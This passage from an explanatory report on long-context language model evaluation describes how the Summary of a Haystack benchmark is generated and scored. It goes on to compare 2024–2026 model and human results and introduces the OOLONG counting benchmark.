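Large average differences in influence can also accompany small differences in accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but in Li and colleagues' English test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied little with position, about half as much as Qwen3-1.7B's. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Qwen3-1.7B has 28, so if depth alone determined the strength of the effect, the larger model's accuracy should have varied more.

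Training does not remove every limit of a model's design. When An and colleagues restricted attention to the nearest 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell sharply once the answer was more than 4,000 tokens from the question, even after training on answers placed anywhere. In principle, information could still have travelled further by passing through several layers. The causal mask is less restrictive because it lets the last token attend directly to every earlier one, and training can strengthen that attention.

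## How Summary of a Haystack is built and scored

Training FILM-7B to find facts anywhere in a long text barely improved its summaries, so a test of search is probably a poor substitute for a test of summarisation. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) at the software company Salesforce built a summarisation test, *Summary of a Haystack*. They released it in July 2024, when several models already had near-perfect scores on the needle-in-a-haystack test. They argued that summarising requires a model to reason over a long text and understand which parts matter more than others, but summaries were difficult to score.

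### Why summaries of long texts are hard to score

Researchers usually score a summary by comparing it with a reference, which is a person's summary of the same text. The most common measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that the two share. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of the recent summarisation papers it surveyed. But two good summaries of an article can use quite different words. In the same study, people's summaries scored against other people's summaries of the same documents had averages of only 25 to 29 out of 100 on one version of ROUGE. The choice of reference also changed how ROUGE ranked summarisation systems. For summaries by language models, the study found little or no correlation between measures of this kind and human ratings.

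Good reference summaries of long texts are also expensive, because someone has to read the whole text first. Existing ones may be unusable too. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *BooookScore* that GPT-4 could complete several published summaries of famous books from their opening words, so it had probably seen them in training. They instead used 100 new books and paid four annotators to mark confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries. This took about 100 hours and cost $3,000, even though the annotators read only the summaries. It measured the summaries' coherence but not their accuracy. *LongEval* (2023) reports that 73% of 162 papers on long-form summarisation included no human evaluation of the models' summaries at all.

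A language model can do the grading instead, but early results were poor. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) collected ten articles on each of 245 news stories and listed the differing answers found in the articles to questions about each story. They then tried several ways of using GPT-4 to grade how many of these answers a summary included. The best had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.37 with human judgements. Ignoring ties, this means that GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on which of two summaries was better about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

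### From one topic to a hundred documents

Laban and colleagues avoided the need for reference summaries by writing the answer key first and the documents afterwards. A haystack starts from a topic, such as three students discussing how to prepare for an exam. A language model proposes about ten subtopics, such as study techniques or managing stress. The subtopics may not overlap, and each must have room for at least three insights, which are specific statements that include a number, date or name. The model then writes about five to ten insights for each subtopic, for example that one student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes every morning. Each insight should belong to only one subtopic and be independent of the others.

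Next, a program creates the documents one at a time. For each, it picks a random set of insights from across the subtopics and prompts a language model to write a text of about 750 words that includes them all. Each haystack has about 100 documents, and every insight appears in at least five of them. The program also records which insights went into which document. Salesforce's code repository for the project, *Summary of a Haystack*, includes these records, so anyone can look up what a summary should contain and which documents it should cite.

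There are ten haystacks, which average 93,000 tokens each. Five consist of news articles about companies, banks and celebrities. The other five consist of conversations, which *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) describes as everyday conversations between two to four people, such as medical appointments and debates. A haystack has 9.2 subtopics on average and a subtopic has 6.75 insights, which makes about 62 insights per haystack. Each subtopic is one task, so there are 92 tasks. Since every insight appears at least five times, documents must contain at least three insights on average.

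The answer key is correct only if each document contains exactly the insights listed for it. For the news haystacks, GPT-4o wrote all the text, using Huang and colleagues' articles as a source of ideas. It removed duplicate subtopics and insights, then sorted the insights into subtopics again, and the researchers dropped any that it moved to a different subtopic. GPT-4o also checked each article for missing or extra insights and revised it up to five times. The researchers inspected the remaining discrepancies and found mostly paraphrases and partial details.

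For the conversations, GPT-4o wrote the subtopics and insights, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogue in short chapters with one insight each. If GPT-4o could not identify the right insight in a chapter, GPT-3.5 rewrote it. Fewer than 1% of chapters needed five attempts.

GPT-4o planned the documents, checked them and graded the summaries. If it tended to mistake a vague mention of an insight for a full statement of it, the same error could affect both the answer key and the grades.

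### The task

A language model turns each subtopic into a question, such as "What do the students discuss regarding stress management?" The model under test receives this question with either the whole haystack or a selection of documents from a retriever. It has to answer in 200 to 300 words of bullet points, each citing its source documents by number in square brackets. An average subtopic has 6.75 insights, each of which appears in at least five documents, so a complete answer needs at least 34 citations.

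The prompt also specifies the number of bullet points, which equals the number of insights in the subtopic. Laban and colleagues included this number to keep the summaries similar in length, because length can distort comparisons between them. Salesforce recommends leaving the prompts unmodified and reporting any change along with the results. This is sensible, given how much adding one line to the prompt changed Claude 2.1's needle scores.

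### The three scores

For each insight in the subtopic, the scorer looks for a bullet that covers it. Let $c_k$ be 1 if a bullet fully covers insight $k$, 0.5 if one partly covers it, and 0 if none does. The Coverage Score is the average of $c_k$ over all $n$ insights, multiplied by 100.

For each insight with at least partial coverage, the scorer compares the set $B_k$ of documents cited in that bullet with the set $D_k$ of documents that contain the insight. Precision is the share of cited documents that are correct, and recall is the share of correct documents that the bullet cites. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is high only if both are high:

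$$F_k=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|B_k\cap D_k|}{|B_k|+|D_k|}$$

The Citation Score is the average F1 over the insights that the summary covers, again out of 100. The Joint Score combines the two measures insight by insight:

$$\text{Joint}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k F_k$$

Citing every document scores poorly because precision is low. For an insight that appears in six of 100 documents, recall would be 100% but precision only 6%, for an F1 of 11%. Leaving out difficult insights can raise the Citation Score, but not the Joint Score. A summary that covered one insight out of five and cited it perfectly would have a Citation Score of 100, but Coverage and Joint Scores of 20.

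### A worked example

Laban and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a summary about exam stress. The subtopic has three insights: one student recommends the Pomodoro technique (a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study), another uses the Calm app, and a third does breathing exercises before bed.

| Insight | Coverage | Correct documents | Documents cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
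| Pomodoro technique | 100 | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 2/7 = 29% |
| Calm app | 50 | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 8/11 = 73% |
| Breathing exercises | 0 | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | none | – | – | – |

The bullet about Calm probably earned only half marks because it named the app and its purpose but left out the 15 minutes each morning. Four of the five documents it cited were correct, but document 54 was wrong, and it left out documents 30 and 80. The Pomodoro bullet included the full insight but cited only one of its five sources.

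The Coverage Score is (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50, and the Citation Score is (29 + 73) / 2 = 51. The Joint Score is

$$\frac{100\times0.29+50\times0.73+0}{3}=21.8$$

Multiplying the two overall scores would have given 25.5. The Joint Score is lower because the better citations belonged to the insight that the summary covered only partly. The summary also had a third bullet, about keeping a structured schedule, that matched none of the insights. Neither this bullet nor its citations affected the score.

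A real GPT-3.5 summary on the same subject, this time with five insights to find, shows how careless citing lowers the Citation and Joint Scores. GPT-3.5 mentioned breathing, physical activity and the Pomodoro technique in general terms and cited documents 46, 54 and 80 in every bullet. It scored 30 for Coverage, 21 for Citation and 6 for the Joint Score. These scores are consistent with partial coverage of three insights, with citation F1 values of 20%, 44% and 0%.

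### People and language models as judges

The scores are calculated from judgments about which bullet in a summary covers which insight. To test whether people agree on these judgments, two of the researchers and two professional annotators graded the same 35 summaries, with 240 insights in all. Their coverage grades had an average correlation of 0.77. When they agreed that a summary covered an insight, they chose the same bullet 95% of the time. Grading a summary took about four minutes because the annotators compared it with a list of insights instead of reading the haystack.

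Two professional annotators then graded 200 summaries, which took 13 hours. Laban and colleagues compared their grades with those of five language models, and tried GPT-4o a second time with nine worked examples in its prompt:

| Judge | Correlation of coverage grades | Same bullet chosen | Cost for 200 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.770 | 95.0% | $325 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.751 | 89.3% | $15.10 |
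| GPT-4o, nine examples | 0.719 | 89.2% | $26.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.716 | 88.9% | $6.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.677 | 87.9% | $23.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.498 | 87.7% | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.495 | 86.7% | $1.30 |

Summary of a Haystack uses GPT-4o with the shorter prompt for scoring, which cost about a fiftieth as much as the annotators. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed slightly better with people, but it cost twice as much and Google limited how often it could be used. The correlation of 0.716 is not directly comparable to the 0.37 in Huang and colleagues' study, because the 0.37 is for whole summaries and the 0.716 is for single insights, which are specific enough to be easy to check.

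GPT-4o chose a different bullet than the annotators did in about one case in nine. In each such case, the Citation Score for the insight depends on the wrong list of documents, so errors in judging coverage also affect the citation results.

GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it might have favoured its own summaries. To check this, Laban and colleagues subtracted the annotators' Coverage Scores from those of three judges. GPT-4o overrated its own summaries by 9.7 points, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overrated the same summaries by slightly more. The researchers found no sign that a judge favoured models from its own developer. Overall, all three judges gave scores about five to seven points higher than the annotators did.

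The overrating was uneven, however, which affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o overrated Claude 3 Sonnet's summaries by only 2.7 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.9. If GPT-4o's own summaries scored seven points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet's, the whole difference could come from the grading. These estimates are rough, because 200 summaries allow only about 20 per model if they were split evenly.

The researchers also tested for a bias towards long bullets. The amount by which GPT-4o overrated a summary had almost no correlation with the length of its bullets (0.02), so GPT-4o treated long bullets much as people did. Long bullets may still have an advantage, because people also give credit for their extra details.

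### Repeated insights in independent documents

Repeating an insight across documents gives a summary several sources to cite, but it also lets a model cover the insight without using all of them. The Citation Score is therefore better evidence than the Coverage Score of how much of the haystack a model used. Suppose a model ignored a random half of the documents. It would miss an insight that appears in five documents only if all five were in the ignored half, which has a probability of about 3%, so its Coverage Score could be almost perfect. With perfect precision and a recall of 50%, the F1 for its citations would be only 67%. A model that overlooked the middle of the haystack would also lose little Coverage as long as the insights were spread throughout.

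The task also requires less judgement than the argument for summarisation would lead one to expect, because every insight in a subtopic counts equally and the prompt gives the number of insights. The model has to separate the planted insights from incidental talk and from material on other subtopics, but it doesn't have to decide which are most important.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the way they generated the documents probably makes the task easier. The documents don't refer to each other or follow a sequence of events, and their insights don't contradict each other. In real interviews about studying, some students would like the Pomodoro technique and others would not, and a good summary would report the disagreement. The focus on names and numbers makes grading more reliable, but it excludes looser ideas that several documents share only in part.

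Artificial text may be inherently easier for models than text written by people. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions were often valid and much cheaper to produce, but they were easier for models than the originals. Neither test involved summarisation, so this is only indirect evidence about Summary of a Haystack.

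Other faults in the data can lower scores. If a document contains an insight that the program did not record, a correct citation of that document counts as an error. Laban and colleagues therefore think a perfect Joint Score is probably out of reach. Belem and colleagues also found that some insights combined several pieces of information, which makes it harder to match each insight with one bullet. A summary that gives only some of an insight's details gets 50 for that insight, whether it includes most of them or very few.

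### A known number of insights and no penalty for length

Someone who asks for a summary of 100 interviews doesn't normally know how many points it should have. Belem and colleagues left this number out of the request when they reused the data. They gave five models sets of two to ten documents, asked for bullet points, and counted the bullets that matched no planted insight. The average share of unmatched bullets ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations.

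Summary of a Haystack calls all of this material hallucination, but little of it was invented. The researchers read more than 700 bullets and found that most of the faulty ones were too general, off the subject or redundant. In the news summaries, fabrication accounted for at most 9% of each model's errors. The Coverage Score ignores all such material, including the bullet about a structured schedule. The test doesn't need a penalty for padding because the fixed number of bullets limits how much a model can add.

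Even with a fixed number of bullets, a model can put more into each one. The Citation Score discourages this somewhat. If a bullet combines two insights with six different sources each and cites all 12 documents, half of its citations are wrong for each insight, so the F1 is only 67%.

Later researchers have handled summary length differently. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) used smaller haystacks of 20 documents, supplied two at a time over a conversation, and kept the Joint Score. Models often exceeded the 300-word limit as the conversation went on, so the researchers shortened every bullet of an overlong summary in the same proportion before scoring it. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) replaced the Joint Score with A3CU, a trained measure of how much content a summary shares with the reference. Its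 F1 version takes precision into account, so irrelevant material lowers the score, but it doesn't check whether the citations are correct.

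## What models and people scored on Summary of a Haystack

Laban and colleagues ran the test in 2024 on ten models, three each from OpenAI and Anthropic and two each from Google and Cohere. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the scores show where long inputs caused trouble at the time and how those models compared with people.

### Ten models, with and without retrieval

Nine of the models could read a whole haystack, about 93,000 tokens, and received its 100 documents in an arbitrary order. GPT-3.5's context window held only 16,000 tokens, so the researchers also gave every model a selection of documents totalling at most 15,000 tokens, or roughly 16 documents.

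Summary of a Haystack compared six retrievers for choosing which documents to give the model. Each retriever scored every document for relevance, and the model received the highest-scoring documents that fit within the length limit. One retriever assigned scores at random, and another counted the keywords that a document shared with the question. Two used embedding models to compare meanings, and a fifth was Cohere's commercial reranker, Rerank 3. The sixth was an oracle that ranked documents by how many of the relevant insights they contained.

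Rerank 3 gave all ten models a higher Joint Score than any other real retriever did. The table shows the Joint Scores of the three models that did best with the oracle:

| Model | Whole haystack | Rerank 3 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with the whole haystack than with Rerank 3. Six other models, not shown, also read the whole haystack and scored between 3.2 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 21.0 (Gemini 1.5 Flash).

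Replacing Rerank 3 with the oracle raised every model's Joint Score, by 4 to 13 points, so better retrieval would have helped them all. Simple keyword counting beat both embedding models for eight of the ten generators. Each document contains insights from several subtopics, and a single vector for the whole document may blur them together, while keyword counting still picks up the matching words.

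### Coverage held up without retrieval, but citation did not

Long inputs affected coverage and citation very differently. This table gives both for five of the models:

| Model | Coverage: random documents | Coverage: Rerank 3 | Coverage: whole haystack | Citation: random documents | Citation: Rerank 3 | Citation: whole haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 | 17.9 | 31.8 | 5.5 |
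| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.5 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 17.7 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 44.2 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 20.4 | 46.8 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.0 | 68.4 | 70.0 | 21.9 | 49.7 | 51.0 |

For every model except Command R+, coverage with the whole haystack was within five points of coverage with Rerank 3. Citation Scores were 9 to 27 points lower with the whole haystack for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Laban and colleagues concluded that a capable enough model doesn't need retrieval to cover the key insights in a large body of text.

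But high coverage is easier to reach because insights are repeated across documents. With about 16 random documents, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 54.0, only 12 points less than with all 100. An insight that appears in six documents has about a two-in-three chance of appearing in at least one of 16 random documents. Someone who found every insight in those 16 would therefore score about 66, which is what GPT-4o scored with the whole haystack. Command R+ scored almost the same with the random documents as with all 100.

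Finding every source was much harder. With the whole haystack, GPT-4o cited an average of 13% of the correct documents for an insight, and 72% of its citations were wrong. With the oracle's selection, it cited 51% of the correct documents, and 34% of its citations were wrong. Its Citation Score was lower with the whole haystack than with the random selection, even though the random selection left out most of the sources. These results fit the LongPiBench experiments, in which models found fewer items when irrelevant text separated them.

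A summary can score high for coverage but low for citation. In one published example, Claude 3 Opus wrote a summary about exam stress from documents that Rerank 3 had chosen. The summary scored 90 for coverage because it included details such as a 30-minute walk each afternoon and 15 minutes of meditation each morning. But it scored only 33 for citation. For example, seven of the documents mention the Pomodoro technique, but Claude cited three documents for it, and only one was correct. The summary's Joint Score was 32.

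The researchers also read some of the low-scoring summaries and found insights that belonged to other subtopics, claims that no document supported, and remarks too general to count as insights, such as saying that all the participants were polite to each other. They did not measure how common each fault was.

### Why Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception

Gemini 1.5 Pro's full-context score was high because of its citations. It covered fewer insights than Claude 3 Opus, but its Citation Score of 51.0 was 18 points above that of the next-best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

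Some of this advantage had nothing to do with length, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also had the best Citation Score with the oracle's short selection. But most of its lead over GPT-4o was specific to long inputs, since it led by about 35 points with the whole haystack and only 9.5 with the short selection.

Laban and colleagues call the model an outlier but don't explain the result. The most likely reason is that Google had prepared it for much longer texts. A haystack filled less than a tenth of its million-token window, and the model was the only one of 17 to pass the RULER tests at 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, had the second-highest Joint Score with the whole haystack, which also supports this explanation. But Flash still scored higher with Rerank 3 (28.7) than without it (21.0), so what the two models shared was not enough to make retrieval unnecessary.

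### How two people compared with the models

At 200 words a minute, a person would need more than six hours to read all 100 documents. The researchers therefore measured human performance in the oracle setting, where two professional annotators saw only the documents relevant to the question, about 15,000 tokens. Together they wrote ten summaries, five from news articles and five from conversations. They had up to two hours for each summary and knew how many insights to look for. They could search the documents for words but could not copy text or use a language model. GPT-4o graded their summaries the same way it graded the models' summaries.

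| Oracle setting | Coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation Score | Joint Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.5 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 73.9 | 56.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.4 | 66.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 | 76.2 | 60.9 | 64.1 | 44.6 |

(The paper's breakdown of precision and recall gives the people's Citation Score as 76.7 instead of 73.9, without explaining the difference.)

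Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o all scored higher than the human annotators on coverage, so the annotators' lead came from citation, specifically from citing more of the correct documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's citations were almost as accurate as the annotators', but it cited 61% of the correct documents and they cited 82%.

The models' lead in coverage may not be real. Compared with human graders, GPT-4o overrated Claude 3 Opus's coverage by 5.9 points and its own by 9.7. Summary of a Haystack reports no such comparison for the summaries that people wrote. If GPT-4o graded those accurately, Claude 3 Opus was about one point ahead of the annotators and GPT-4o was well behind them. If it overrated everyone equally, the models' lead is unchanged. On this evidence, the best models of 2024 were about as good as people at finding the insights in 15,000 tokens of relevant text.

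People cited sources better than the models did partly because they put in more effort. The annotators were told to look for further sources whenever they found an insight. Their precision stayed near 80% throughout each session while their recall rose steadily, so the extra time went into finding documents they had missed. The models had no comparable period for going back over the text. Laban and colleagues think people could score higher with more time and a reminder to check their work, and they warn against treating 56.1 as an upper limit.

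Ten summaries are also a small sample. The models' scores are averages over all 92 tasks, and the researchers assume that the annotators' ten were typical. Comparing people and models on the same ten tasks would have removed this doubt. The estimate also doesn't show how people would do with a whole haystack, because no one tried it. It is therefore fairer to compare the human score of 56.1 with the 43.4 that GPT-4o scored with the oracle than with its full-context score of 11.4, which comes from a different task.

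### What happened when the relevant documents came first or last

In the main experiment, the relevant documents were scattered through the haystack. Laban and colleagues also tested three models on haystacks sorted so that all the relevant documents came at the start or at the end. The resulting Joint Scores were:

| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
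| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

The first two columns are good evidence that position mattered, because the relevant documents were grouped together in both. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher and Claude 3 Opus 8 points higher when those documents came last. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8 points higher when they came first.

The experiment had no condition with the relevant documents grouped in the middle, so it can't confirm the lost-in-the-middle effect, although the paper says it does. In the random order, some of the relevant documents lie in the middle, but irrelevant documents also separate them. Either difference from the sorted orders could have lowered the scores. Grouping might help with citation in particular, because once a model has found one source, the others are nearby.

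If grouping the relevant documents raised scores by five to eight points, that would explain all three models' results without any loss in the middle. This rough estimate assumes that the score changed evenly from one end of the input to the other. GPT-4o's average over all positions would then be about 19, halfway between 13.8 and 24.1, and its score in random order was 7.5 points lower. The same calculation gives a difference of 6.2 points for Claude 3 Opus and 5.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A benefit of this size is plausible, since removing most of the irrelevant documents raised GPT-4o's score by 32 points. If grouping had no benefit, the middle must have been much weaker than the ends. Running the test with the group in the middle would show which explanation is right.

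Gemini 1.5 Pro's 47.1 on the sorted haystack is the highest Joint Score of any model in the paper, above the 44.6 it reached in the oracle setting. The oracle setting therefore doesn't give an upper bound. Its 15,000-token limit leaves out some of the sources, so even perfect citing would earn a Citation Score of only about 84, whereas the sorted haystack contained all of them. The annotators scored 9 points above Gemini's sorted-haystack result, compared with 11.5 above its oracle result, though they worked from the shorter oracle selection.

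*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* comes closer to testing whether models neglect information in the middle. In its conversational version of the task, the model updates its summary after each pair of documents. The researchers assigned the documents to turns at random and counted which ones the models cited. After eight turns, 20% of the citations were to documents from the eighth turn, and 8% each were to those from the second and third. An even split would be 12.5% per turn. Models also cited documents from the first turn more often than those from the middle turns. These figures are averages over all the models, and the imbalance was generally smaller in the stronger ones.

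This is evidence that models neglect the middle of a conversation, but the cause may differ from that of neglect in the middle of a single long input. A model that keeps revising its own summary may stop citing an early document because a previous revision dropped it, even if the model could still find the document in the conversation.

### Scores since 2024

The same study tested 13 models on this smaller version of the task. When the models received all 20 documents in one message, GPT-4o had a Joint Score of 23.9, OpenAI's o3 scored 30.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 31.2. When the documents arrived in pairs over several turns, GPT-4o's score fell to 10.6, o3's to 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 24.9. Listing the same pairs in a single message gave almost the same scores as the original one-message test, so the loss came from spreading the documents over a conversation.

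The 31.2 comes from smaller haystacks than the 37.8 that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in 2024, so the lower score doesn't show a decline. The smaller haystacks have a fifth as many documents, and each insight appears in three of them instead of at least five, so one missed or wrong citation changes the score for an insight much more. The researchers also used a later version of GPT-4o than the original experiment did, so even its two scores don't isolate the effect of the shorter input.

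*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) used the original haystacks but not the Joint Score. For 62 of the 92 tasks, a human expert compared four summaries with a reference summary and picked the best and worst. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote all four. Summaries based on retrieved documents got the best ratings, followed by those based on the full haystack. Two methods that summarised the text piece by piece came last. The expert judged the summaries' content, so retrieval seems to have helped this model with more than citations. In the 2024 results, some of the weaker models, such as Command R+, also covered more insights with retrieval than without it.

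Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores on the full test in *REMORY*, published in October. They gave whole haystacks to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and ran all 92 tasks. It scored 72.5 for coverage, 56.6 for citation and 43.4 for the Joint Score. That Joint Score is higher than any model achieved in 2024 with the documents in arbitrary order.

Qwen's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro's 37.8 is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol graded the summaries this time. A different judge could easily shift coverage by a few points, as the 2024 comparison with human graders showed. Qwen's lead over most of the older models is too large for a change of judge to explain. Its Citation Score was 40 points above GPT-4o's, and citation depends less on the judge. A fairly small open model of 2026 can therefore cite sources from 93,000 tokens far better than most leading commercial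 models could two years earlier.

Xia and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a model needs the whole text at the time it answers. Programs that work on long tasks often replace their earlier history with a summary to free space in the context window. The researchers did the same with the haystacks and then added a set of vectors that a separate network had learned to produce from the full text:

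| What Qwen3.8-27B received | Average input (tokens or vectors) | Coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole haystack | 96,872 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Summary only | 1,393 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Summary and learned vectors | 5,024 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 43.4 |

With the vectors, Qwen matched its full-context Joint Score using about a twentieth of the input. It covered fewer insights but cited them better. Using the same space for more summary text made almost no difference. The gain from the vectors was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.2, so its size is uncertain. With the short summary alone, Qwen cited sources as well as it did with the full haystack.

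There appear to be no published scores on this test for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so it isn't known whether any of them would exceed the human estimate of 56.1 under the original conditions. Their results on needle searches are no substitute, because those tests don't require a model to collect every source of a claim. Running the 92 tasks with full haystacks would take about 8.6 million input tokens, which would cost roughly $86 at OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, plus the cost of writing and grading the summaries.

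## Other tests that require the whole input

Needle tests are easy to score, but a model can pass them while ignoring nearly all of the text. Summaries draw on more of the text but are hard to score. Several newer tests try to avoid both problems by asking for a number, a date or a list, which a program can check but the model has to work through much of the input to find.

### How much of the text matters

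Suppose a company has 2,000 messages from customers. If the question is what one named customer ordered, a single message holds the answer, and deleting the other 1,999 wouldn't affect it. But if the task is to count the complaints, deleting any complaint changes the answer.

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference with two terms from earlier research. Dispersion is how widely the relevant information is spread through the input, and scope is how much of the input the answer depends on. A single needle has low dispersion and low scope. Eight-needle search has higher dispersion, but its scope is still low because the needles make up a tiny part of the conversation. Summary of a Haystack is in between, since each question concerns one of about nine subtopics. The complaint count has high dispersion and high scope.

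High scope is difficult for attention. An average over all 2,000 messages can represent the share of complaints, but adding or removing one complaint changes that share by only 0.05 percentage points. To get the exact number, a model probably has to write down its judgements as it goes, which lengthens its output.

Some questions about a whole text, however, can be answered without reading all of it. If 60% of the messages are complaints, then complaints will be the majority in about 97% of random samples of 100 messages. A model could therefore skip most of the input and still correctly say whether most messages are complaints.

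### OOLONG: counting many small judgements

OOLONG has an artificial part, OOLONG-synth, and a natural one. To build OOLONG-synth, Bertsch and colleagues took ten existing collections of short labelled texts, such as phone messages marked as spam or not spam. They removed the labels, gave each text a date and a user number, and joined the texts until they nearly filled the chosen input length. The model might have to count the spam messages, count those from certain users, or determine whether spam was more common before or after a certain date. At an average of 57 tokens per message, an input of 8,000 tokens holds about 130 messages and one of 128,000 holds about 2,100.

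To keep the individual judgements easy, the researchers dropped any text that GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick both labelled wrongly. They also varied the mix of labels at random, so that a model could not do well by assuming an even split. The test has 400 questions at each input length, but there are 25 questions per input, so the score at each length depends on only 16 different inputs.

The natural part, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons. One question is "Total number of rolls in this episode?", and others ask for the last spell cast in each of several episodes. Fans had recorded these details by hand, which gave the researchers an answer key. One episode is about 55,000 tokens, and the longest input, 24 episodes, is 1.3 million. The players digress, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them, so a transcript is hard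 to cut into independent pieces.

The table gives scores, in per cent, for five of the nine models:

| Model | Synth, 8,000 tokens | Synth, 32,000 | Synth, 128,000 | Real, 55,000 | Real, 118,000 | Real, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 47.9 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 | 50.6 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
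| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 27.4 | 20.8 |

No model reached 50% on the artificial texts at 128,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest at that length, although it had scored well below GPT-5 at 8,000 tokens.

Some of the lowest scores are poor measures of how well a model read the text. On the artificial texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro increasingly reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. Google's interface then returns nothing, which scores zero, whereas a cut-off reply from another model can still earn credit. A filter against reciting training data also blocked some of Gemini's replies. Neither problem occurred with the transcripts, where Gemini was the best model.

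DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the artificial texts than a program that guessed. Bertsch and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's replies, and 60% contained no answer. They think DeepSeek-R1 ran out of space because it tried to label every message before identifying the relevant ones. 17% of the replies included some discussion of whether the task was possible.

### Which step fails

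An OOLONG question requires a model to find the relevant texts, label each one and combine the labels. To test the labelling step, Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels into the input and ran GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano again. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the input's length. The gains were not consistently largest for the longest inputs, although these contain the most texts to mislabel and should have gained most if wrong labels had caused the decline. GPT-5 nano, the weaker model, did not gain more than GPT-5 either. The researchers conclude that the models fail mainly at finding and combining the information, which seems right for these two models.

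On short inputs, GPT-5 nano scored higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but beyond 64,000 tokens it scored about the same at both. The researchers suggest that at high effort the model lists a label for every text, which works only while the context window has enough room left.

Questions about dates were the hardest. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano was more than four times as large when the answer was a date as when it was a label.

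The scoring rule itself also makes long inputs harder. For a numerical question with true answer $y$ and the model's answer $\hat y$, the score is

$$0.75^{\,|y-\hat y|}$$

The score depends on the absolute size of the error. A model that is 2% off scores 0.75 on a count of 50, where it has missed by one, but about 0.003 on a count of 1,000, where it has missed by 20. A model that counted with the same relative accuracy at every length would therefore appear to get much worse as the texts grew. Questions that ask for a label or a date don't have this problem, so a breakdown by both length and answer type would show how much of the decline comes from the scoring rule.

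### OOLONG scores from 2026

OOLONG was still difficult for leading models in 2026, although few researchers have published full-context results for the newest ones. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) describes the older RULER tests as largely saturated for the best models, but not yet OOLONG-synth. The leading model it tested was GPT-5.4, released in March.

Other scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a full-context score of 59.2% for GPT-5, but this is an average over 199 questions on inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, so it doesn't contradict the 46.4% at 128,000 tokens or show an improvement on it.

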